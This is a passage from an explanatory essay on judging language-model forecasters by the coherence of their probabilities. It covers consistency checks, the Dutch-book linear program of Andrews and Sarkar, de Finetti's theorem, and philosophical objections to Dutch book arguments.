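Adding up the profits requires deciding whether to adjust for the number of questions in each check. CondCond uses four questions and Negation only two, so an arbitrageur has more opportunities to profit on CondCond. When Paleka and colleagues ran GPT-4o on questions about 2028, its average score was 0.044 on CondCond and 0.033 on Negation. Dividing by the number of questions reverses the order, giving 0.011 for CondCond and 0.016 for Negation.

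### Building the test

Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all resolved between May and August 2024, after the training cutoff of every model in the study. They also had language models write questions from news articles. News mostly reports things that have happened, so the answer to most of these questions would have been "yes". To balance the answers, GPT-4o replaced names and places, turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. The researchers used 1,000 of the resulting questions. The set about 2028 has another 900 questions.

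GPT-4o then combined the questions into the groups that each check requires. It first rated how sensible each combination was, to avoid questions that link unrelated topics, such as SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

The instructions for the language model that rejects wrongly related questions show how hard it is to keep the evaluator's judgement out. For the Consequence check, the model must reject a pair if deriving the second claim from the first takes any additional assumption. One example to reject pairs "at least 50 percent of the world's population lives in Asia by 2050" with "Asia has at least 3 billion residents by 2050", because the implication depends on the size of the world's population. An example to accept is the inference that a computer that can receive emails must be connected to the internet. But email can travel over a closed local network, so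 this inference needs an assumption too.

For the news questions, the researchers also had a model with internet access look up the outcomes. They discarded 2,095 of the 4,762 questions, either because the model could not resolve them or because its answer differed from the source article's. The remaining questions have a clear "yes" or "no" answer, as the negation check requires. Nobody can filter the 2028 questions this way until the events are over.

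### What the 2024 models did

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Several ran in two versions, one of which had to reason before answering. The forecasters received each question separately. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score of someone who always answers 50%, from the analysis because very weak models would have inflated the link between consistency and accuracy.

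The table gives the correlation between the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee against forecasters on each check and the forecasters' Brier scores. Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last two columns show how often o1-mini failed.

| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news |
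|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
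| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 | – | – |

With the frequentist score, the correlations for all ten checks together rise to 0.85 and 0.66. Under either score, the checks differ widely in how well they predict accuracy. The Cond check predicted it very well on both sets of questions, while the Or check hardly predicted it.

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, which takes a question, generates the related questions needed for a consistency check, and gets a base model's answers to all of them. It then calculates the arbitrageur's new prices and returns the one for the original question. The new answers can still be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting the first answer against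 the second gives about 0.55, and correcting the second against the third gives about 0.65, so the first two still differ. Repeating the procedure helps, but the cost grows quickly. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only a few checks.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on the news questions after four rounds. All columns except the last give average guaranteed profit.

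| Corrected on | Negation | Paraphrase | Cond | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting the forecaster on one check made it much more consistent on that check. But correcting on Negation doubled the violations of Cond and worsened the Brier score. Violations of Cond can increase because the procedure adjusts each question against its own negation and does nothing to preserve the relation Cond tests, between P, Q given P, and both together. Correcting on Paraphrase or ExpEvidence improved accuracy somewhat, but the researchers concluded that there was no reliable gain.

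This is consistent with the claim that the arbitrageur's prices beat the original ones in every outcome, because that guarantee covers all the questions in the group together, and ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one of the new prices. If the original answers are 0.5 for P and 0.6 for the other question, the arbitrageur lowers the price of P to 0.449. If P then happens, the new forecast for P is worse than the original, and the overall profit comes from the other question.

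### Later evidence

More recent work confirms that a more accurate forecaster need not be more consistent on every check. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions that language models had written from news articles. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not consistency. The model's forecasts improved. On the 2028 checks, the average profit an arbitrageur could guarantee against it fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026, and its frequentist score fell by 4%. (The main text gives 44% and 19%, but these don't match the detailed results in the appendix.) Violations fell by 75% on the And check and by 67% on the Consequence check, but rose by 46% on the Negation check.

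Researchers disagree about how often current systems fail such checks. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that simple checks catch only very bad forecasters, and that frontier agents rarely fail them outright. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 with web search had an average squared error of 0.047 on negation pairs, which corresponds to two probabilities whose sum misses 1 by about 0.22. Its errors were therefore typically larger than the threshold Paleka and colleagues use.

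Yuan and colleagues also ran the best test so far of whether imposing consistency improves accuracy. They took GPT-5.1's answers to 1,587 questions, generated related questions for each, and compared several ways of reconciling the answers.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum-to-1 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent set of answers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Another language model, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
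| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Model trained on outcomes and consistency, with access to the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

Of these methods, only the untrained language model made the forecasts less accurate, although it removed every inconsistency. Averaging ten runs gave more accurate forecasts than the nearest consistent set, but left more than half of the inconsistency. The trained model did best, but its gain shrank to 2.7% when the researchers withheld the reasoning behind the original answers. Most of the improvement seems to have come from better evidence about which of two conflicting answers to trust.

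A made-up example in the same paper shows why this matters. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent answers are 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction brings the two answers, taken together, closer to the truth, but someone who only wanted to know the first now gets 45% instead of the correct 40%.

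### Whether a track record can justify the constraints

Evaluators accused of bringing in an undeclared theory of probability could cite these correlations in reply. They could say that the constraints don't need a foundation in logic or betting, and that it is enough that forecasters who satisfy them tend to be more accurate. A doctor can likewise rely on a symptom without knowing why the disease produces it. This justification would still come from outside the answers being tested, but it would be empirical, so further evidence could overturn it. Paleka and colleagues use the correlations to argue only that consistency can stand in for accuracy until the outcomes are known.

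The evidence is too thin to support all ten constraints. The analysis included at most 14 forecasters, several of which were versions of the same model. With 14 forecasters, a correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the And, Cond and CondCond checks exceed that on both sets of questions. The correlations may also partly reflect general ability, since better models do better at most things. The same forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for guaranteed profit on all ten checks.

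A newer study, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), found a stronger link between coherence and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about stock returns and, using a linear version of the betting score, obtained a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the training data of several models may have covered the period of those returns. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model that had memorised the outcomes would be perfectly coherent. It would also be perfectly accurate, so memorisation could account for part of the correlation.

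A forecaster can also easily be consistent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the Paraphrase, ExpEvidence and Negation checks. By their formulas, it passes seven of the ten checks and fails only But, Cond and CondCond. Those three best predicted accuracy on the news questions, perhaps because a forecaster cannot pass them by hedging. But a forecaster can pass all ten by treating each basic question as the toss of a separate fair coin, so that it gives 0.25 to "P and Q" and 0.75 to "P or Q". Its Brier score on the basic questions is 0.25, the same as for always answering 50%. A correlation between consistency and accuracy among existing models therefore doesn't protect an evaluator against models trained to pass the checks, a danger that Paleka and colleagues acknowledge.

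The correlations come from questions that resolved within a few months, so applying them to forecasts about 2028 assumes that the relation holds over longer periods and for much better models. The outcome-based scores are also open to question. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that information about the outcomes can leak into such tests in many ways, and that good results in them may not carry over to real forecasting.

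Measuring accuracy also requires some of the theory that the track record was supposed to replace. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome add up to 0.52 whether or not the event happens. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 would have given 0.50. Incoherence therefore reduces accuracy on the Brier score as a matter of arithmetic, and part of any correlation between the two comes from the scoring rule itself. The plain gap would not have this effect, because both pairs of answers would then total exactly 1. Evaluators have a good reason to prefer the square, since a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely minimises the expected squared gap by saying 70%, but minimises the expected plain gap by saying 100%. However, that reason relies on expected values, and therefore on probability theory.

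Evaluators' treatment of Negation is the clearest sign that they do not rely on the track record alone. On the news questions, forecasters who violated it less were, if anything, slightly less accurate, and the model that Chandak and colleagues trained became more accurate while violating it more. An evaluator who cared only about prediction would have to consider dropping the check, or even rewarding violations in domains where the correlation is negative, but nobody proposes this. The natural response is that the sample is small, that the questions are odd, or that the correlation will turn positive with more data. These responses are reasonable, but people give them because they already believe that the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1.

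## Testing every implication of the probability axioms at once

A forecaster can pass all ten of the checks that Paleka and colleagues use and still give incoherent probabilities. Suppose three candidates are running and only one can win. A forecaster gives each candidate a 50% chance. For any two of them, the forecaster gives no chance that both will win and is certain that one will. If the conditional answers fit these, the forecaster passes every check, because the probabilities for any two candidates are coherent on their own. The error appears only when all three candidates' probabilities are added together, since they total 150%.

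The evaluator could add a check for three rival candidates, but another forecaster might then give inconsistent probabilities for four. Instead of using a list of checks, Andrews and Sarkar ask a model for the probabilities of a fixed set of events and calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by combining bets on them. By de Finetti's theorem, this profit is zero only if the answers satisfy everything that the probability axioms imply for those events.

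### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti (1937) proved in *La prévision* that a Dutch book exists against a finite list of stated probabilities exactly when no probability distribution assigns them all.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out a geometrical proof that starts by writing each admissible outcome as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each event that happens. For an event and its negation, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probability distribution gives the outcomes weights that sum to 1, and the probability of an event is the total weight of the outcomes in which it happens. The coherent forecasts are therefore exactly the weighted averages of the rows. In the example, they form the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which includes the forecast (0.7, 0.3) but not (0.5, 0.6).

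Nobody can make a Dutch book against a coherent forecast. Under the weights behind the forecast, each bet costs exactly what it pays on average, so the bettor's average profit on any set of bets is zero. If the average is zero, the profit can't be positive in every outcome.

An incoherent forecast lies outside the set of weighted averages. Because that set is convex, it has a single point nearest the forecast, and every outcome is at least as far from the forecast as that point is, measured along the direction from the forecast to the point. A bettor who stakes money in proportion to the step from the forecast to the nearest point therefore profits in every outcome. For (0.5, 0.6), the nearest point is (0.45, 0.55). Both numbers fall by 0.05, so the bettor sells equal bets on the event and its negation.

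Andrews stresses that the theorem holds in both directions, so a forecaster who passes can't fail any further test of the axioms on the same answers. A list of selected checks doesn't offer this guarantee.

### The linear program

Andrews and Sarkar keep the guaranteed profit finite by capping the total stake at 1. Their score is

ℓ(p) = max over stakes b with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

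Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. As with the logarithmic score, the bettor chooses the bets with the best worst case, which means finding the largest amount t such that some set of bets earns at least t in every outcome. The condition for each outcome is linear in the stakes, so this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

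The events in the main test concern a stock's return on the next trading day. Andrews and Sarkar divide this return by the standard deviation of the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, and call the result z. They split the possible values of z at −1, 0 and 1, which gives four outcomes. They ask about 14 events, each a different combination of one, two or three of these outcomes. In one of their examples, the best bets use only three of the 14 events.

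| Event | z below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or more | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z is between −1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 |
| z is between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 |
| z is between −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges and sells the same amount on the wide one. The purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722. If z falls between −1 and 1, the bettor wins a third of a unit on one narrow range and pays out the same amount on the wide one. Otherwise, nobody pays anything. The bettor therefore makes a profit of 0.0111 in all four outcomes.

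The score also has a meaning that doesn't involve betting. It equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance is the largest change to any single answer:

ℓ(p) = min over coherent forecasts q of [ max over events i of |qᵢ − pᵢ| ]

In the example, the answers become consistent if the probabilities of the two narrow ranges are raised to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and the probability of the wide range is lowered to 0.8056. Each answer moves by 0.0111, and no smaller adjustment would make them consistent.

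*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof of this known equivalence. Suppose q is the nearest coherent forecast and d is the largest difference between its probabilities and the stated ones, p. If the outcomes came up with the probabilities in q, a bettor with stakes bᵢ would make an average profit of Σᵢ bᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most d because the stakes total no more than 1. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than an average one, so the score is at most d. The minimax theorem of game theory gives the other half of the proof, that some set of bets guarantees a profit of d.

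### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. The models saw a stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name, and answered each question in a separate session, to four decimal places. The 15 models included Mistral Small 3.2, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model released shortly before the first trading date, received 345,500 of the 365,100 queries.

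GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit of stake. The profit reached 0.01 on only six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005, so even the best model was measurably incoherent. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. On average, making its 14 answers coherent would have required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

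Accuracy varied much less than guaranteed profit, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by profit and by Brier score still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit and only 32 in Brier score.

The narrow range of Brier scores is probably due as much to stock returns as to the models. If z followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on the 14 events, near the middle of the observed range. Next-day returns are so hard to predict that even a good model has little room to do better. On a more predictable subject, accuracy might vary as much as coherence does. Brier scores also depend on what happened on 50 particular days, which adds noise that the profit calculation avoids because it doesn't use outcomes.

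Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when the questions had richer logical links. Adding 16 questions about combinations of two stocks' returns raised the average profit by 0.0024 over asking about each stock separately. Adding questions can never lower the profit, because the bettor can ignore them, so they also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about stock A alone and four about both stocks. In the "linked" sets, the four joint questions split one range of stock A's returns into four cases, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" sets, each joint question belongs to a different range and only has to be no more probable than that range. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

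A small error almost always breaks an equation but often leaves an inequality intact, so a forecaster with the same random errors in both kinds of set would also score higher on the linked ones. The model's higher score therefore doesn't show that it reasons worse about linked questions.

The other experiments kept the 14 events and changed how Andrews and Sarkar put the questions to GPT-OSS-120B.

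| Change | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Stating how often each range occurred in the last 60 days | Lower |
| Telling the model to count those frequencies and start from them | Much higher |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Much higher |
| Asking about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Asking about two events together, neither of which contains the other | Higher |
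| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Averaging up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |

Averaging helped little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, so the model's incoherence is mostly not random noise. The incoherence nearly disappeared when the model received all the questions at once, which suggests that it can apply the rules when it can identify which answers must be consistent with each other. An evaluator could truthfully report that the same model is incoherent or nearly coherent about the same events. Andrews and Sarkar treat separate sessions as the main case because users ask their questions separately.

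Irrelevant remarks had the largest effects. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the notes increased incoherence, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and another expressing a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

A note like the last one could do this by pulling both answers in the same direction. If a model would otherwise give 0.5 to an event and 0.5 to its complement, and the note pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7, both become 0.52. The guaranteed profit is then 0.02, ten times the model's usual average. But it isn't clear that this is a failure of coherence, because the requester has a hunch favouring the event in one session and the complement in the other. A forecaster who gives these hunches a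 little weight has different evidence in the two sessions, and the axioms don't require probabilities based on different evidence to sum to 1. Andrews and Sarkar accept that some of the notes may carry information, though they think most should still leave the answers coherent. The coffee note is better evidence of a fault, since it is equally uninformative in every session.

### How bad a failure is

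De Finetti's theorem does not rank incoherent forecasts. For an event and its negation, Andrews and Sarkar's linear score is half the gap between 1 and the sum of the two answers. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 therefore get the same score as answers of 0.89 and 0.01, because both sums are 0.1 away from 1. The same is true of the squared-gap score.

| Answers | Linear score | Logarithmic score | Nearest coherent answers, linear | Nearest coherent answers, logarithmic |
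|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.449 and 0.551 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.966 and 0.034 |

If the total stake is capped, a bettor earns the same from a gap of 0.1 anywhere on the scale. The logarithmic rule rewards proportional changes, so raising a price from 0.01 to 0.034 has a large effect. The choice of score also affects how an evaluator would correct the answers. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) makes the general point that the nearest coherent credences depend on how one measures distance and, for some measures, on the direction of measurement.

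The two scores can even rank forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose two forecasters each answer ten unrelated pairs of questions, each pair about an event and its negation. One gives 0.5 and 0.62 on a single pair and is coherent on the other nine. The other gives 0.5 and 0.6 on all ten. The first forecaster has the worse linear score (0.06 against 0.05), but the second has a much worse total logarithmic score (0.102 against 0.015). The linear score depends only on the bets that are most profitable per unit of stake, so nine of the second forecaster's ten mistakes don't affect it. Andrews and Sarkar saw the same effect in their data. When they scored the questions about two stocks together, without any joint questions, the result was the higher of the two separate scores.

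Statisticians noticed long before language models that the severity of incoherence depends on the denominator. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the guaranteed loss by the amount that either the forecaster or the bettor puts at risk. If the forecaster buys a $1 bet at a price of 0.6, the forecaster risks $0.60 and the bettor $0.40. The table applies four scores to two forecasts for three candidates, exactly one of whom will win. The forecasts and the rates relative to the bettor's risk come from the same researchers' *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999).

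| Score | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per unit of total stake (Andrews and Sarkar) | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Loss relative to what the forecaster risks | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Profit relative to what the bettor risks | 0.333 | 0.429 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.170 | 0.205 |

The probabilities in each forecast add up to 1.5. The forecasts are equally bad on two of the scores, and the second is worse on the other two. A bettor who wants the best return on the money at risk doesn't sell a bet on the third candidate in the second forecast, because selling a $1 bet for $0.20 puts another $0.80 at risk.

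In principle, an evaluator can avoid the problem by asking only whether a Dutch book exists. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) recommends using Dutch books to test whether a model's answers can count as a probability distribution. But a strict test fails a forecaster who says 0.5 and 0.5001, so in practice the evaluator has to choose a tolerance, which requires a way to measure how large an inconsistency is.

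Some models would keep their order under a different measure. One alternative is to cap each bet separately, and *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) uses a version of this. If every cap is 1, the score is the smallest total change that would make the answers coherent. For 14 events, this score is between 1 and 14 times Andrews and Sarkar's. GPT-OSS-120B's average would then be at most 0.029 and Mistral Small 3.2's at least 0.199, so GPT-OSS-120B would still be more coherent, though models with closer scores could change places.

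### What the evaluator still chooses

An evaluator who picks from a list of checks can influence the result, since one model may do well on Negation and badly on Cond while another does the reverse. Andrews and Sarkar test every implication, so once they have fixed the events and the score, they have no checks left to choose.

But they do have to choose which events to ask about. With four outcomes, they can ask about every possible event. Two stocks have 16 joint outcomes and therefore 65,534 events, of which they ask about 44. Four days of returns for one stock have 256 joint outcomes, so the number of possible events has 78 digits. A model whose answers are perfectly coherent might therefore become incoherent if asked about one more event.

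The questions also don't test conditional probabilities, although the Cond and CondCond checks were among the best predictors of accuracy in Paleka and colleagues' study. The method could include conditional questions, because de Finetti had already extended the betting argument to bets that are cancelled if a condition fails. A fixed set of questions also can't show whether a model updates its predictions coherently. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, test this by comparing a model's current prediction with the average of the predictions it forecasts making after seeing new data. A model can fail that test even if all its current answers are consistent with each other.

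The evaluator also decides which outcomes are possible. Andrews and Sarkar repeated the test for single days two, five and ten years ahead, when some of the companies may no longer be listed. They told the model to assume that the stock survives. Without that instruction, a careful forecaster might put the chance of delisting within ten years at 30% and count delisting as a "no" to any question about the return. The probabilities of a return below zero and a return of zero or more would then add up to 0.7, and an evaluator using the four-outcome table would calculate a guaranteed profit of 0.15 from this reasonable forecast. Kato warns that if the evaluator enters a wrong relation between the questions, the statistics may be valid but refute the wrong claim.

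The table of outcomes also contains more than logic in the narrow sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, authors differ over which truths the axioms require a forecaster to be certain of. Some versions cover only the truths of propositional logic, which hold because of words like "not" and "or". Others cover all logical truths, or all necessary truths. Arithmetic, not propositional logic, guarantees that a number between −1 and 1 lies either between −1 and 0 or between 0 and 1. A forecaster bound only by propositional logic could deny this and give the three probabilities in Andrews and Sarkar's example without breaking an axiom. Nobody would want such a forecaster, but under this version of the axioms only the evaluator's table rules it out.

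### Coherent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is perfectly coherent whatever events the evaluator asks about, so testing more of the axioms' implications would not reveal the problem with the forecasts.

Dragonevskiy found something similar in a real model. On a test with the same linear score, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had a median guaranteed profit of 0.0001. But the model was almost certain of nearly everything, including claims about fictional things for which an honest answer would be close to 0.5. Dragonevskiy concluded that part of its apparent coherence was overconfidence.

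Dragonevskiy also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to reduce the profit that a bettor could make against it. The median profit on negation pairs fell from 0.24 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs the model's accuracy on a reasoning test dropped to chance. Some failed runs produced answers of 0.5 to everything, and others produced extreme answers that were consistent with each other but no longer matched the facts. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on questions with known answers prevented this in most of ten further runs, but this requires the known answers that consistency checks were supposed to make unnecessary.

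Incoherent answers can also be well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often things happen. In an example of Kato's, an event happens half the time. A model always correctly assigns the event a probability of 0 or 1, but assigns 0.5 to its negation. Both kinds of answer are perfectly calibrated, although the two never sum to 1. People who only ask about the event have no reason to care about the inconsistency, but people who ask about the negation do, because the model's answer about the event shows that it could have given a more informative one about the negation.

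Using the linear program therefore commits the evaluator to probability theory more broadly and more explicitly. An evaluator who runs separate checks can defend each one on its own, perhaps as a useful warning sign, and drop any that prove unhelpful. But Andrews and Sarkar's score penalises a forecaster for violating anything the axioms imply about the chosen events, so an evaluator who uses it needs to defend the axioms as a whole. De Finetti's theorem identifies the forecasters who are open to a sure loss, but the evaluator needs a further argument to show that this is a fault in a forecaster who never bets.

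## The Dutch book argument and what it assumes

De Finetti's theorem is about the prices of bets and does not by itself imply anything about what anyone should believe. The Dutch book argument combines it with premises from outside mathematics to conclude that credences which violate the probability axioms are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument to Frank Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability* (1926), which mentions the losing bets only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what Ramsey meant to show. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz knew of no satisfactory statement of the argument when he attempted one himself.

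A fairly complete version has four premises:

1. A person's credence in an event fixes the price they consider fair for a bet on it. With a credence of 0.6, the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is $0.60.
2. The person will buy or sell the bet at that same price.
3. The person values a package of bets at the sum of what they would pay for each bet alone.
4. If someone's prices expose them to a sure loss, there is something wrong with their beliefs.

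The argument also needs the converse of the theorem, that coherent credences never lead to a sure loss. To show why, Alan Hájek points out in a survey also called *Dutch Book Arguments* that everyone who violates the axioms will eventually die, but this is no reason to obey them, because people who obey them die too.

### Credences as prices

The prices at which people will bet can differ from their credences for ordinary reasons. Weatherson (1999), in *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, is more confident that Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy than that the Yankees will win the next World Series. He would still rather bet on the Yankees, because nobody is likely to settle the Oswald question and pay out. Someone a dollar short of the bus fare home may accept terrible odds for a chance to win that dollar.

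The usual reply is to assume an ideal case in which somebody settles every bet and the prizes come in units of value to the bettor ("utility") instead of dollars. But Hájek points out that philosophers usually define these units through another theorem. According to this theorem, which also goes back to Ramsey's essay, anyone whose preferences obey certain rules, including transitivity, acts as if they had coherent credences. The theorem is already an argument for coherence, so the Dutch book adds little, and the rules about preference need their own defence.

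The argument also has a problem with how the price is calculated. In a standard example from Pruss (2014), someone has a credence of 0.6 in P and 0.6 in not-P. They value a $10 ticket on each at 0.6 × $10, or $6, so they buy both at $5.50, paying $11 to win $10. But the expected value rule normally used in the argument gives losing a weight of 1 − 0.6, or 0.4, while this person's credence in losing is 0.6. If they use their own credences as weights, the expected profit on each ticket is 0.6 × $4.50 − 0.6 × $5.50, or −$0.60, and they refuse to buy. The most they would pay is $5 a ticket, and buying both at that price loses no money.

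The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Brian Hedden with drawing attention to this assumption. He calls it Negation Coherence, the rule that a person's credence in not-P is 1 minus their credence in P. The negation check enforces the same rule, so on this point the betting argument assumes what an evaluator would want it to prove.

The argument's defenders can answer that the person's credences are still faulty because they lead the person to put two values on one ticket. The ticket is worth $6 to the person if they multiply the prize by their credence, but only $5 if they include the price in each outcome. With coherent credences, the two calculations always agree. This is a good reply, but it no longer depends on a sure loss.

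### Separate prices for buying and selling

Darrell Rowbottom, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia also reports, notes that the seller of a bet collects money now and may have to pay later, while the buyer pays now and may collect later. Selling can therefore be worth more than buying at the same price, and for a bet about 2028 the difference might be considerable. An evaluator can remove this difference by supposing that all the money changes hands when the bet is settled.

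The statistician Peter Walley raised a more serious difficulty, which is that someone with little evidence may not have a single fair price for a bet. In his theory, each bet has a highest price at which the person would buy it and a lowest price at which they would sell it, and the two may differ.

Suppose someone will pay at most 0.3 for a bet on P and at most 0.3 for a bet on not-P, where each bet pays 1. Buying the bet on not-P for 0.3 gains them 0.7 if P is false and loses them 0.3 if P is true. Selling a bet on P for 0.7 has the same results. So this person buys a bet on P at 0.3 or less, sells it at 0.7 or more, and does neither at prices in between. A bookmaker who sells them both bets collects at most 0.6 and pays out 1, and one who buys both bets from them pays at least 1.4 and gets back 1, so neither bookmaker has a Dutch book.

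With ranges like this, the buying prices for an event and its negation must still sum to *at most* 1, because someone who would pay 0.6 for each of the two bets faces a sure loss. According to Weatherson, modern Bayesians who follow Isaac Levi and Richard Jeffrey allow imprecise credences and require only that some probability distribution fits within them. An evaluator could test a model for this by asking for the lowest and highest reasonable probability of each event and checking whether any distribution fits within those bounds.

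Existing tests don't give models this option. Andrews and Sarkar told their models to return a single number, and repeated the question if a reply had the wrong form. Filbry and colleagues likewise collect one probability for an event and one for its complement, and require the two to sum to 1. A model whose opinion about both P and not-P is "somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7" has to give a single number for each, and its score depends on how it converts that opinion into numbers. The midpoints, 0.5 and 0.5, are coherent. If it instead reports what it would pay for a bet on each, the numbers are 0.3 and 0.3, and Andrews and Sarkar's formula gives a guaranteed profit of 0.2, about the average for the worst model they tested.

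The example of Ellsberg's urn shows why some people think a range can be the more rational opinion. In Weatherson's version, the urn contains 30 yellow balls and 60 that are red or black in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and each of four bets pays £1 if it wins.

| Bet | What we know about the chance of winning | Dempster–Shafer credence |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
| Yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
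| Red or black | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |

Many people would rather bet on yellow than on red, and on "red or black" than on "black or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know. No single set of coherent credences explains both choices. The first requires a higher credence in yellow than in red, and the second requires the reverse, because black appears in both of its bets.

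The last column comes from a theory by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, in which credence in a claim measures the evidence that supports it. Someone with no evidence about P can have a credence of zero in both P and not-P. In the urn example, 1/3 of the evidence supports yellow, and 2/3 supports "red or black" without favouring either colour. If people value each bet at their credence in winning it, the theory gives the preferences that many people have.

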